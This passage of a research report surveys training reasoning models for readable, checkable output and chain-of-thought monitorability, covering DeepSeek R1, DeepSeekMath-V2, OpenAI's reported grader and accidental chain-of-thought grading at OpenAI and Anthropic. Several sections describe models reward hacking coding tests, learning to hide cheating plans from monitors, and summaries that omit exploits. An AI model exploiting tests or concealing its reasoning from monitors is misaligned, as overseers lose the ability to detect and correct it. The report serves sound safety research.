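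Barkallah and colleagues needed a stricter kind of faithfulness than Kim and Lee did. If the rewriting model repairs a flawed step, the checker will approve an argument that the original proof didn't contain. They added an optional loop in which a model compares the two versions and corrects discrepancies, but they acknowledge that faithful rewriting is "not trivial". They suggest training models to write in the modular format from the start, which they expect to add little difficulty compared with finding a correct proof.

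Formal mathematics avoids much of this problem because software can check the rewritten proof too. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes a system that starts with machine-generated Lean proofs that already pass the checker. It extracts fragments as separate lemmas, proves them, and rebuilds each original proof around them. This improved the proofs' structure and readability, which the checker doesn't measure.

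A rewriter can instead be trained to teach. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) gives a model a question with its known solution and trains it to write explanations for a weaker student model. The model's reward rises with the probability that the student assigns to the solution after reading the explanation. Repeating the solution would raise that probability, so a second reward term favours explanations in which each step makes sense to the student. The method resembles checkability training, but it has no sneaky role, so the student gets no practice at rejecting a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

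Rewriting can also lower coverage, the share of questions the system answers, instead of accuracy. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) built a system that rewrites each solution as a series of small changes, each of which must cite a source, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate model judges check every change, and the system withholds the answer if it can't produce a version they accept.

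The method certified answers to 105 of 185 expert-level questions, and 96 of those answers matched the answer key. It declined the other 80, although the solver had answered 58 of them correctly. Two language models that rated their confidence in each answer did about as well. When the researchers kept each model's 105 top-rated answers, 97 and 98 were correct. Rewriting helped more on 95 proofs with planted errors. The judges caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions, while a model reading the whole proof caught 20, but the two methods did equally well on arithmetic mistakes. If a customer can use only certified answers, withholding 58 correct ones is a large loss that a simple accuracy score would not show.

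### What a second pass would cost

The percentage a translator adds to the bill depends mostly on how long the solver thinks. If a solver costs \$10 per million tokens written and \$2 per million read, writing 10,000 tokens on a hard question costs 10 cents. A translator at the same prices reads those tokens for 2 cents and writes a 1,000-token justification for 1 cent, adding 30% to the bill. On an easy question, the solver might write 500 tokens for half a cent. Reading those and writing 500 more would cost 0.6 cents, adding 120%.

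A translator at a fifth of the price would add only 6% on the hard question, but it would have to be good enough to follow the solver's work. Kim and Lee's translator was the same size as their solver. The developer could save a little by having the solver skip its own explanation. By Leike's standard, 30% is a lot for a general chatbot, since even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. That tax would matter less to a customer who already pays people to check the results.

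The user also has to wait. At 100 tokens a second, the solver in the hard example takes 100 seconds and the translator takes at least another 10. A product could show the answer first and add the justification when it is ready, but the user would then see the answer before they could check it.

Kim and Lee needed the true answer to every training problem so that they could label proofs for the verifier, set the sign of the translator's reward and instruct the sneaky translator. Once trained, the translator can work without these answers, but it is unknown whether it would stay reliable on kinds of questions that nobody can grade. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that where trusted answers are missing, a verifier might learn from other signals, such as whether a model's answers agree with one another.

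Finally, a translated justification need not show how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on whether the final answers match. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, but it matters when the solver is an agent writing software. If the solver passed a test by exploiting a flaw in it, the translator could write a clear justification of the code that never mentions the exploit, so anyone looking for misconduct would still have to read the solver's chain of thought.

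## Do frontier developers train their models to be checkable or readable?

DeepSeek trained R1, a released model, for readability by rewarding it for keeping its chain of thought in one language. It reports that the same reward slightly lowered performance in a small test model. It also trained a specialised model to write mathematical proofs that a learned checker accepts. The most specific public claim about OpenAI is a press report of an automatic grader, but the report doesn't show that OpenAI rewards work for being easy to check. No known disclosure shows a frontier developer using the full prover–verifier method, with a weaker verifier and a sneaky prover, on a model it released.

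A published training method is the strongest evidence when it comes with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the method and measures what changes. Outsiders then know that the developer trained for legibility and have some idea of how much this reduced performance. A developer's bare statement is less useful because it may leave out the details needed to judge it. Press reports from unnamed sources are weaker still, since readers can't tell how much the sources knew or whether the technical details were reported accurately. A developer's silence shows very little, because developers keep many training details secret for commercial reasons, and one that never mentions readability may still reward it in training.

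### A reward for reasoning in one language

To stop R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese from recurring in its successor, R1, DeepSeek added what *DeepSeek-R1* calls a language consistency reward, the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward in both of R1's stages of reinforcement learning. Leaving aside a separate reward for format, a right answer to a maths problem earned 1.9 if 90% of its reasoning was in the target language. A wrong answer earned 1 even if all its reasoning was in that language, so a right answer could never earn less than a wrong one.

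Because DeepSeek scores each attempt relative to the others at the same question, the effect of the language reward depends on how many attempts are right. Suppose that half of the 16 attempts are entirely in the target language and the other half are 90% in it. Where some attempts are wrong, suppose that the right and wrong ones are each split the same way. The relative scores would then be:

| | Entirely in the target language | 90% in the target language |
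|---|---|---|
| All 16 attempts are right | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 8 are right: score of a right attempt | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| 8 are right: score of a wrong attempt | −0.9 | −1.1 |

When the model solves a question on every attempt, the attempts' rewards differ only because of language, and the formula turns that small difference in reward into a large difference in score. Correctness matters far more when the model solves the question half the time. This may be one reason the language reward reduced accuracy only slightly, since it has the most influence on questions where accuracy can't improve. But it has just as much influence when all 16 attempts are wrong, and there it could discourage a mixed-language approach that might eventually have worked.

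Counting words is a very limited measure of readability. A chain that repeated one English word for ten pages would get the full reward on an English question, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct or in a sensible order.

### What readable reasoning cost

DeepSeek tested how the reward for consistent language affected performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it, starting from the same readable examples as R1. The model's reasoning stayed consistent with the reward but mixed languages more and more as training went on without it. The reward made little difference to scores on a mathematics test and slightly lowered scores on a coding test. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning in one language and find it easier to read.

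This is good evidence that DeepSeek knowingly gave up some performance for readability, but weak evidence of how much R1 lost. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and a model of that size might lose more or less than a small one. The result also can't be compared with the 20-point legibility tax, because reasoning in one language is much easier than convincing a verifier when a sneaky prover is trying to fool it.

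DeepSeek also tested R1 at several points in its development. It first fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with the language reward. A further round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced the final model. These are the percentages it scored:

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After the first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
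|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The 19-point gap on the AIME between the first two columns may not reflect a heavy tax on readability, because R1-Zero had completed its reinforcement learning and the model in the second column had not yet had any. DeepSeek attributes the second model's low score to the small number of examples.

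Comparing R1-Zero with the model in the third column is fairer, since both were trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The readable model was worse at mathematics and science but much better at coding. Even here, readability is only one possible cause of the lower scores. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, against 41,000 for R1. For the last fifth of its training, R1-Zero could also write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, twice R1's limit in this stage. Its performance jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit.

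R1 was still competitive, despite whatever performance it gave up. The final model scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. In January 2025 it also tied for first with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. R1's reasoning also did well in the outside legibility tests described earlier.

### Readable examples and preferred answers

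DeepSeek put more work into readable examples than into the language reward. It had R1-Zero write several chains of thought for each of thousands of problems, and kept those that were readable and ended in the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, then a language model rewrote more of it in that style and people checked the results. DeepSeek later collected about 600,000 more reasoning samples, throwing out chains that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

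DeepSeek calls its motivation for the first set of examples "primarily product-driven". Users found reasoning more engaging when it sounded like a person thinking, so R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style is mostly the result of its own design choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. A developer can therefore train a model to write a chain of thought that is pleasant to read but may not reveal what the model is doing.

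The final answers needed rewriting too, because R1-Zero gave only the result after its reasoning. DeepSeek had another of its models, V3, write a clear solution from the question and that reasoning. The company told V3 to show the key steps, add no new ones and not try to solve the problem itself.

V3 acted as a translator when it rewrote the solutions, though nobody had trained it to satisfy a verifier. DeepSeek then trained R1 on the rewritten solutions, so R1 learned to write that way itself. R1 can therefore answer customers without a second model, which avoids the extra cost and delay of translating every answer.

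Preparing the data added little to the computing cost. Assuming a rental price of \$2 per GPU hour, DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero and R1 cost \$294,000, including about \$10,000 (5,000 GPU hours) to create the fine-tuning datasets. Much of that data served purposes other than readability, so the computing cost of readability alone was probably lower. The estimate excludes annotators' pay and the cost of training the base model.

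In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek also rewarded answers for being helpful. V3 compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned from its preferences. V3's instructions were to look for mistakes and then to consider whether each answer was helpful, relevant and concise, which they defined as clear and not verbose. Only the final answer counted, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. (A separate reward for harmless output did cover the reasoning.)

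DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because the model could learn to exploit them. In one run with the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. Like the prover–verifier tax, this loss of ability came from optimising for a judge's opinion, and DeepSeek limited it by using the rewards only briefly.

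Other developers that train on preferences probably reward clear writing in the same indirect way. This makes answers more readable, but it can also make wrong answers harder to spot, as it did in the experiments on human feedback described earlier.

### A proof writer graded on rigour

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it found them hard to check. Ten months later, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) described a DeepSeek model that writes proofs and grades them. They wanted a reward that would penalise faulty reasoning even when the answer was right, and that would also work for theorems, many of which have no numerical answer to check.

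They trained the model as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, generated proofs and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof with every step clearly justified scored 1. A proof with sound logic but minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0.
2. They trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof and predict its score. If the mathematicians' score was $s$ and the prediction was $s'$, the verifier earned $1-|s'-s|$.
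3. They closed a loophole in that reward, which let the verifier give a bad proof the right low score while inventing the flaws. Mathematicians rated a set of critiques, and the researchers used the ratings to train a "meta-verifier" that judges whether the flaws are real and justify the score. Including its judgement in the verifier's reward raised the average rating of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.
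4. They trained the proof writer, using the verifier's score as its reward.

The writer was a poor judge of its own work. When asked to write a proof and then assess it, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made it produce a self-critique after every proof and changed the reward to

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself, and $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-critique. An output in the wrong format earns nothing. If the self-critique gets full marks ($m=1$), the rewards are:

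| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A proof with a fatal flaw earns some reward only if it admits the flaw. Leaving out details lowers the reward by at least 0.38, even when the logic is sound. This penalty encourages legibility, because a proof with missing steps may be correct but hard to follow.

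The method also resembles checkability training in that it alternates between training the verifier and training the writer, and the writer's new proofs become training material for the verifier. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to check any flaws it reported. A proof got a low score if enough critiques held up, and a score of 1 if none did. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

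DeepSeek's method has no sneaky prover, so the verifier never trains against a model trained to deceive it. The verifier is also no weaker than the writer. The writer starts each round as a copy of the verifier, and the final model does both jobs. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were hard to judge. The same problem might not arise for DeepSeek, because its verifier produces a written critique and follows a detailed rubric, while theirs produced only a score.

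Shao and colleagues did not test for a legibility tax. Mathematicians graded some of the final proofs for correctness, but the reported results do not include how quickly readers could check the proofs or how many errors they missed. Shao and colleagues also report no comparison with a similar model trained without the demand for rigour, so we can't tell whether that demand reduced accuracy.

The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This took a great deal of computing. The model started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof. These critiques are a useful warning, but the reader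 must either trust them or check the proof independently.

Developers have an obvious reason to reward rigour in proofs, because a proof with gaps may not count as a solution. The incentive is weaker when customers can use a correct result without seeing how the model got it, as with much software. DeepSeekMath-V2 is also a specialised model, so it does not by itself show that DeepSeek trains its general-purpose models the same way.

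### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At about the same time, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on the company's difficulties in developing GPT-5. According to The Decoder's summary of that reporting, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI was relying increasingly on reinforcement learning and especially on a "universal verifier", a system that automatically rates the quality of a model's answers, even in subjective tasks such as creative writing. The Olympiad model had also used it.

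If the report is accurate, OpenAI had found a way to grade answers that a program can't compare with a known result. That would be an important change from recipes like R1-Zero's. It would also let OpenAI reward clarity, since a model that can rate a story can presumably rate an explanation.

The report does not establish that OpenAI used it for this purpose. The "universal verifier" may be nothing like the weak judge in checkability training. A grader that could look up facts, or use more computing than the model it was grading, could judge a badly explained answer correctly, so training with it would do little to make the model explain itself well. The summary doesn't mention a weaker judge, deliberately deceptive answers or any test with human readers. It describes the system as grading answers and doesn't say whether the chain of thought was graded too.

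The link to the Olympiad model is not good evidence about released models either. In a post reproduced in Kellogg (2025), *Bluesky Thread*, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei distinguished that model from GPT-5. He called it an experimental research model and wrote that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

OpenAI did present the techniques behind the model as general. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap* reports that the company had optimised the model "very little" for the competition, and that it worked entirely in natural language, without tools such as a code interpreter. Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said that "public releases nowadays have high requirements for level of polish". This suggests that OpenAI does further work on a research model before selling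 it, but polish could mean almost anything from tone to reliability, and a polished answer can still contain an error that its readers miss.

OpenAI may have given up most of o3's performance gains to make the model usable in ChatGPT. The Information reported, citing two people involved in o3's development, that most of the published gains disappeared when OpenAI turned the model into a version that could follow ChatGPT users' instructions. One source said the company had to "dumb down" the chat version, which The Decoder attributes to too little training for real conversation. But the sources are unnamed, and they are not reported to have said that clear writing caused the loss.

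### What system cards and reasoning summaries can show

A system card mainly reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and its account of training can be very general. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card says in its section on data and training that the company trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning to think before they answer. That description fits both a developer that rewards clear explanations and one that rewards only correct results. To tell which, an outsider would need to know what the graders rewarded, which parts of the output they saw and how much weight each reward had.

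The evidence gathered here also does not show whether Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI reward clarity, readable code or ease of review. DeepSeek's openness may give a misleading impression of how the developers differ. It published its language reward in full, including the formula, but outsiders could not tell a company that used a similar reward without publishing it from one that had never considered it.

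Many products show users a summary of the model's reasoning, but a clear summary doesn't prove that the reasoning itself is readable or that the developer rewarded it for clarity. A separate model may have written the summary and tidied up a chain of reasoning that few people could follow.

A summary can also leave out an exploit, just as a translator's justification can. Suppose a coding model fails to fix a bug, finds that the test checks only one input, and writes code that returns the expected output for that input. The summary "The model examined the test and revised the function until it passed" would be accurate but omit the trick. It also wouldn't help much with checking the code, since it gives no reason to think the function works on other inputs.

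*DeepSeek-R1* uses "summary" differently, to mean the final answer that R1 writes after it finishes reasoning. DeepSeek describes how it trained the model to write these answers, which is direct evidence of a readability objective. DeepSeek also released R1 openly, so anyone can run the model and compare its answer with the preceding reasoning.

Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed model, but its developer could publish a test of whether summaries help. It could give reviewers a mix of right and wrong answers, show half the reviewers the summaries, and count the errors each group caught. If the summaries made people more confident without helping them find more errors, they would help the product's appeal more than oversight. To learn whether the summaries were faithful, the developer would also have to compare them with the full chains.

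### What happened to the prover–verifier team

Kirchner and colleagues did this work as OpenAI's Superalignment Games team. Superalignment was OpenAI's name for its work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The researchers hoped legibility training would help people evaluate the work of such systems, whereas DeepSeek wanted legible output to please users and to get proofs right.

Three of the paper's six authors, Harri Edwards, Jan Leike and Yuri Burda, had left OpenAI by the time it appeared in 2024. A footnote marks their contributions as work done while at the company. Leike had the most senior role in OpenAI's safety research, so the project may have lost support as well as expertise when he left. This could help explain why OpenAI has no known follow-up that applies the method to a released model.

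The departures are only weak evidence that OpenAI abandoned the idea. The footnote gives no reason for them, and it does not apply to Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen or Nat McAleese. The paper also describes the method in enough detail for others to use it, as Kim and Lee's later reproduction shows. OpenAI could have continued the work privately with different people, and those who left could have taken their interest in legibility to other companies.

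### The evidence by developer

The published sources are from 2025, so they describe models that are no longer the newest. Developers may have since added or dropped any of these objectives.

| Developer | Objective | Target | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1) | Keep the text in one language | Reasoning | *DeepSeek-R1* | Strong that DeepSeek used it; weak on the cost in R1, because the ablation used a much smaller model |
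| DeepSeek (R1) | Learn a readable style from rewritten examples | Reasoning and answer | *DeepSeek-R1* | Strong that DeepSeek used it; no separate measure of the cost |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Give helpful, clear and concise answers | Answer | *DeepSeek-R1* | Strong for readability; no evidence that errors became easier to find |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeekMath-V2) | Write complete, rigorous proofs and assess them honestly | Answer | Shao and colleagues | Strong for this specialised model; no measure of the legibility tax |
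| OpenAI | Earn high ratings from a "universal verifier" | Answer, as reported | The Decoder, summarising The Information | Weak that OpenAI used it in released models; none that it rewarded checkability |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | Think before answering | Reasoning and answer | OpenAI | A developer's statement, too general to settle whether it rewarded readability |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Not established | Not established | None | No conclusion either way |

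## Why do developers avoid rewarding readable reasoning?

A model rewarded for acceptable reasoning may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. This is the main safety argument against grading chains of thought, and OpenAI now recommends hiding them from automated graders. The evidence for this argument is strongest where a reward penalises signs of misconduct. It is weaker for a reward like DeepSeek-R1's, which only encourages reasoning in one language, and the argument mostly does not apply to grading final answers.

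### How a penalty can teach concealment

Kirchner and colleagues raised this concern when they proposed leaving the chain of thought alone and having a second model write the explanation. Suppose, for example, that a coding model earns 1 point when its code passes the tests and loses 1 point if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Honest attempts at a hard task pass a tenth of the time, so they earn 0.1 points on average. Cheating openly earns 0, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, so it would favour hiding the plan. The penalty would work as intended only if the model couldn't cheat without writing the plan down, or never tried doing so during training.

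In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to check the reasoning of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model for reward hacking during training. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it. GPT-4o caught it much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers also tried making a monitor's verdict part of the reward. The model still cheated, but it learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning.

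The same thing happened in a much smaller model. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, to write short Python programs. It saw two of the three tests for each program and earned its reward by passing those two, so it could succeed by writing code that returned the expected outputs. It earned more if a monitor reading its reasoning saw no cheating. For about 400 training steps it cheated less. Then it learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. Had the researchers stopped at step 400, the penalty would have looked like a success. (They had first fine-tuned the model on examples of cheating, so the experiment can't show how often a model would start cheating by itself.)

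Not every reward on reasoning creates this incentive. DeepSeek's language reward counts words, so a plan to cheat written in English scores as well as an honest plan. Using a language model to rate reasoning for clarity or quality is riskier, because the model may give an objectionable plan a lower score even though nobody told it to look for one.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines for the reinforcement learning of frontier models. They recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also say graders should still penalise a model that tries to exploit its test environment. A developer following both rules would punish cheating that shows in the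 model's actions without grading its reasoning. OpenAI calls the guidelines initial and expects them to change, so they are better evidence of what the company intends than of what happens in every training run.

OpenAI has also accidentally let graders see chains of thought during part of the training of several released models. It discovered this by building a detection system and scanning earlier training runs. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. The company concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, and asked outside researchers to comment on a draft of its findings. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is their response.

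OpenAI's main stated reasons for its conclusion were that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the same monitorability score, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking's training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered this moderately strong evidence against a large effect but thought it could miss a narrow one. Suppose the grader marked the model down only when it mentioned a goal of gaining power, and this happened in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million of all attempts. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Over a very long training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest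 of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. Redwood's reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at about 3%, and thought OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

Even in that scenario, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a particular harmful act. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, which they would want before giving it more freedom.

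Anthropic's known lapses affected a larger share of training. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the organisation lists three:

- **Claude Opus 4:** graders saw chains of thought, apparently because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid this.
- **Claude Opus 4.6:** a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.
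- **Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6:** a separate technical error exposed it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and went unnoticed while Anthropic trained all three models.

Anthropic reported the later two cases as errors, which implies that by then it meant to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. Redwood says protecting monitorability had not been a top priority for Anthropic because the company did not rely much on it when arguing that its models were safe. Redwood's post also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, before OpenAI's own lapses became known.

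Redwood's reviews do not cover Google. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, co-authored the position paper in which Korbak and colleagues urge frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. That shows support for the idea within the company but does not establish what information Google gives its graders.

Keeping graders away from reasoning should take little work. Redwood Research guessed that someone could have spotted Anthropic's larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of what the reward model received, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. A developer could also change only the chain of thought in a sample of attempts and see whether the reward changes. This work costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model, so a developer's decision not to grade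 reasoning is weak evidence of whether it would accept a large loss of accuracy.

### Rewards on the answer can still change the reasoning

A developer that never grades reasoning may still end up with reasoning that misleads a monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* explains the two ways described earlier that this can happen, both of which start with a reward for safe-looking outputs. Anwar and colleagues found a similar effect when the reward was only for task success.

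They used two more tasks that a model could exploit. In one, the model answered hard mathematics questions, and the grader accepted the right answer or any negative number. In the other, it translated mathematical statements into Lean, and the grader checked only that the result compiled, so a meaningless statement could pass. On both tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though nobody had rewarded the model for fooling it. The model often wrote what looked like a genuine attempt, with correct intermediate steps, then gave an output that exploited the grader's flaw. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse.

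The reasoning was already readable, so a reward for readability would not have helped. The researchers had a language model score the final versions from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow the reasoning) and for coverage (how fully it set out the steps to the answer).

| Reward | Python: legibility / coverage | Mathematics: legibility / coverage | Lean: legibility / coverage |
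|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 4.00 / 0.81 | 3.97 / 2.13 | 4.00 / 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 4.00 / 1.67 | 3.95 / 3.27 | 4.00 / 0.97 |

Coverage scores also need careful interpretation, because a model can give a full account of its steps that is still false. Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor raised coverage on two of the three tasks, although the model fooled the monitor more often on both.

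These were small models on tasks with obvious flaws, and the researchers gave the mathematics model hints to encourage it to try negative answers. Evidence from frontier models has been mixed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scales then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much on average. But monitorability declined on some tasks that the models could do with little reasoning, where their chains of thought became shorter during training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is more optimistic. Its title suggests that training on verifiable answers can improve monitorability without being designed to.

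OpenAI's later work is less reassuring. Its earlier post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, treated poor control as a safety advantage, since a model that can't shape its reasoning should find it harder to hide anything in it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. Better base models and some architecture changes also let models do more without written reasoning. The researchers call both measures, control over reasoning and performance without it, imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

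Training on the outputs of earlier models could also pass on problems. If accidental grading has taught one model to leave something out of its reasoning, a successor trained on its outputs may leave it out too, even if the successor's own reasoning is never graded. Redwood Research thinks this inheritance and the spillover from answer rewards could each plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It warns against focusing too much on whether developers train on chains of thought.

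Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents were not the main cause. His explanation, also a guess, is that Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between the space for thinking and the space for output, and sometimes think in the output, so pressure on one affects the other.

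### A reward for informative reasoning

If ordinary training can make reasoning less revealing, leaving the chain of thought alone may not be the safest policy. Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker and their co-authors propose rewarding the chain of thought for being informative about the output, without having a monitor judge whether it looks acceptable. They measure informativeness by mutual information, which is how much knowing the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output.

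In the version that Anwar and colleagues tested, the model writes 16 chains of thought for each prompt, each followed by an output. Let $\pi(o \mid z, x)$ be the probability that the model gives output $o$ after prompt $x$ and chain $z$. The estimate for one attempt is

$$\hat{I} = \log \pi(o \mid z, x) - \log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o \mid z_k, x)\right)$$

The first term is high if the output follows naturally from the attempt's own chain. The second subtracts how well the output follows from an average chain for the same prompt. The researchers then adjust the result for output length, rescale it, cap it and add it to the task reward. Some invented probabilities show what the estimate favours before those adjustments.

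| Attempt | Probability of the output after its own chain | Probability after each of the other 15 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain explains an answer that the other chains do not support | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| The model answers −1 whatever it has written | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All 16 chains honestly reach the same answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

A model that writes sensible mathematics and then always gives a negative number earns no extra reward, because its reasoning doesn't affect its answer. It can earn the extra reward without hiding a plan to cheat, either by answering as its reasoning suggests or by cheating only in attempts where its reasoning leads to cheating.

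On the Python task, adding this reward led the model to unlearn cheating even while it was also rewarded for satisfying the monitor. Cheating never emerged on the mathematics task, and it fell on the Lean task but remained common enough to matter. Coverage rose to 2.60, 3.33 and 2.47 on the three tasks, and legibility stayed close to 4.

Informative reasoning need not be informative about misconduct, however. Let $Y$ be the property a monitor is looking for, such as whether the model cheated. With $O$ for the output, $Z$ for the chain and $X$ for the prompt, the total splits into two parts:

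$$\underbrace{I(Z;O \mid X)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{I(Z;Y \mid X)}_{\text{about } Y} + \underbrace{I(Z;O \mid X,Y)}_{\text{about the rest of the output}}$$

The monitor needs the chain of thought to show whether a program cheats, but the reward can rise even if the chain only makes the program's exact wording easier to predict. The model could also put the information in a private code that the monitor can't read. Anwar and colleagues found that this did not generally happen, but they acknowledge that it could.

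They also tested whether a more capable model would game the reward, using GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions. When they told the model in the prompt that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made its answer predictable, 55% of the chains contained at least two copies of the answer, up from 4%. A judge model classified only about 1% of attempts as deliberate gaming. The mutual-information estimate was about a quarter higher than with the standard prompt, a rise the researchers did not consider meaningful.

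The same test gives the clearest figures for what the reward might cost in accuracy:

| Prompt | Trained for the task only | Trained with the mutual-information reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.4% | 81.6% |
| Told that predictable answers earn reward | not tested | 91.3% |
| Told exactly how the estimate works | 89.8% | 90.0% |

A loss of ten points would be serious for a commercial model, but it appears with only one of the prompts. The reward could plausibly cause a real loss, because it is zero when every attempt reaches the same answer, and a model could therefore earn more reward by varying its answers on questions it already gets right. But that would not explain why the loss disappeared when the prompt described the reward, and the difference may just reflect variation between training runs.

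A later paper by Anwar, Bakker, Christos Louizos and David Krueger applies the reward in a separate stage after a model's main training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) summarises its results. The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable: one through training that compressed its chains of thought, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage, the extra stage helped monitors predict unsafe responses and also helped probes, which look for signs of a property in a model's internal activity. The summary gives no figures for these gains and doesn't mention any loss of capability, so it doesn't show whether the ten-point loss was real.

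A repair stage would suit a frontier developer better than a new reward throughout training, because the developer could measure monitorability before and after the stage and discard the result if accuracy fell too far. The developer would also need to decide whether its own rules allow such a stage. No grader judges the reasoning, so the model isn't penalised for an honest admission, but the training still changes the reasoning to earn a reward. Korbak and colleagues' warning about rewarding the chain of thought directly would apply until someone shows the method is safe in larger models.

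### What a missing reward can tell outsiders

A developer may leave readability out of its rewards to protect monitorability, or because it doesn't care whether anyone can follow the reasoning. The published reward would look the same in both cases, so the absence of a readability term is not evidence that the developer refuses to accept the legibility tax.

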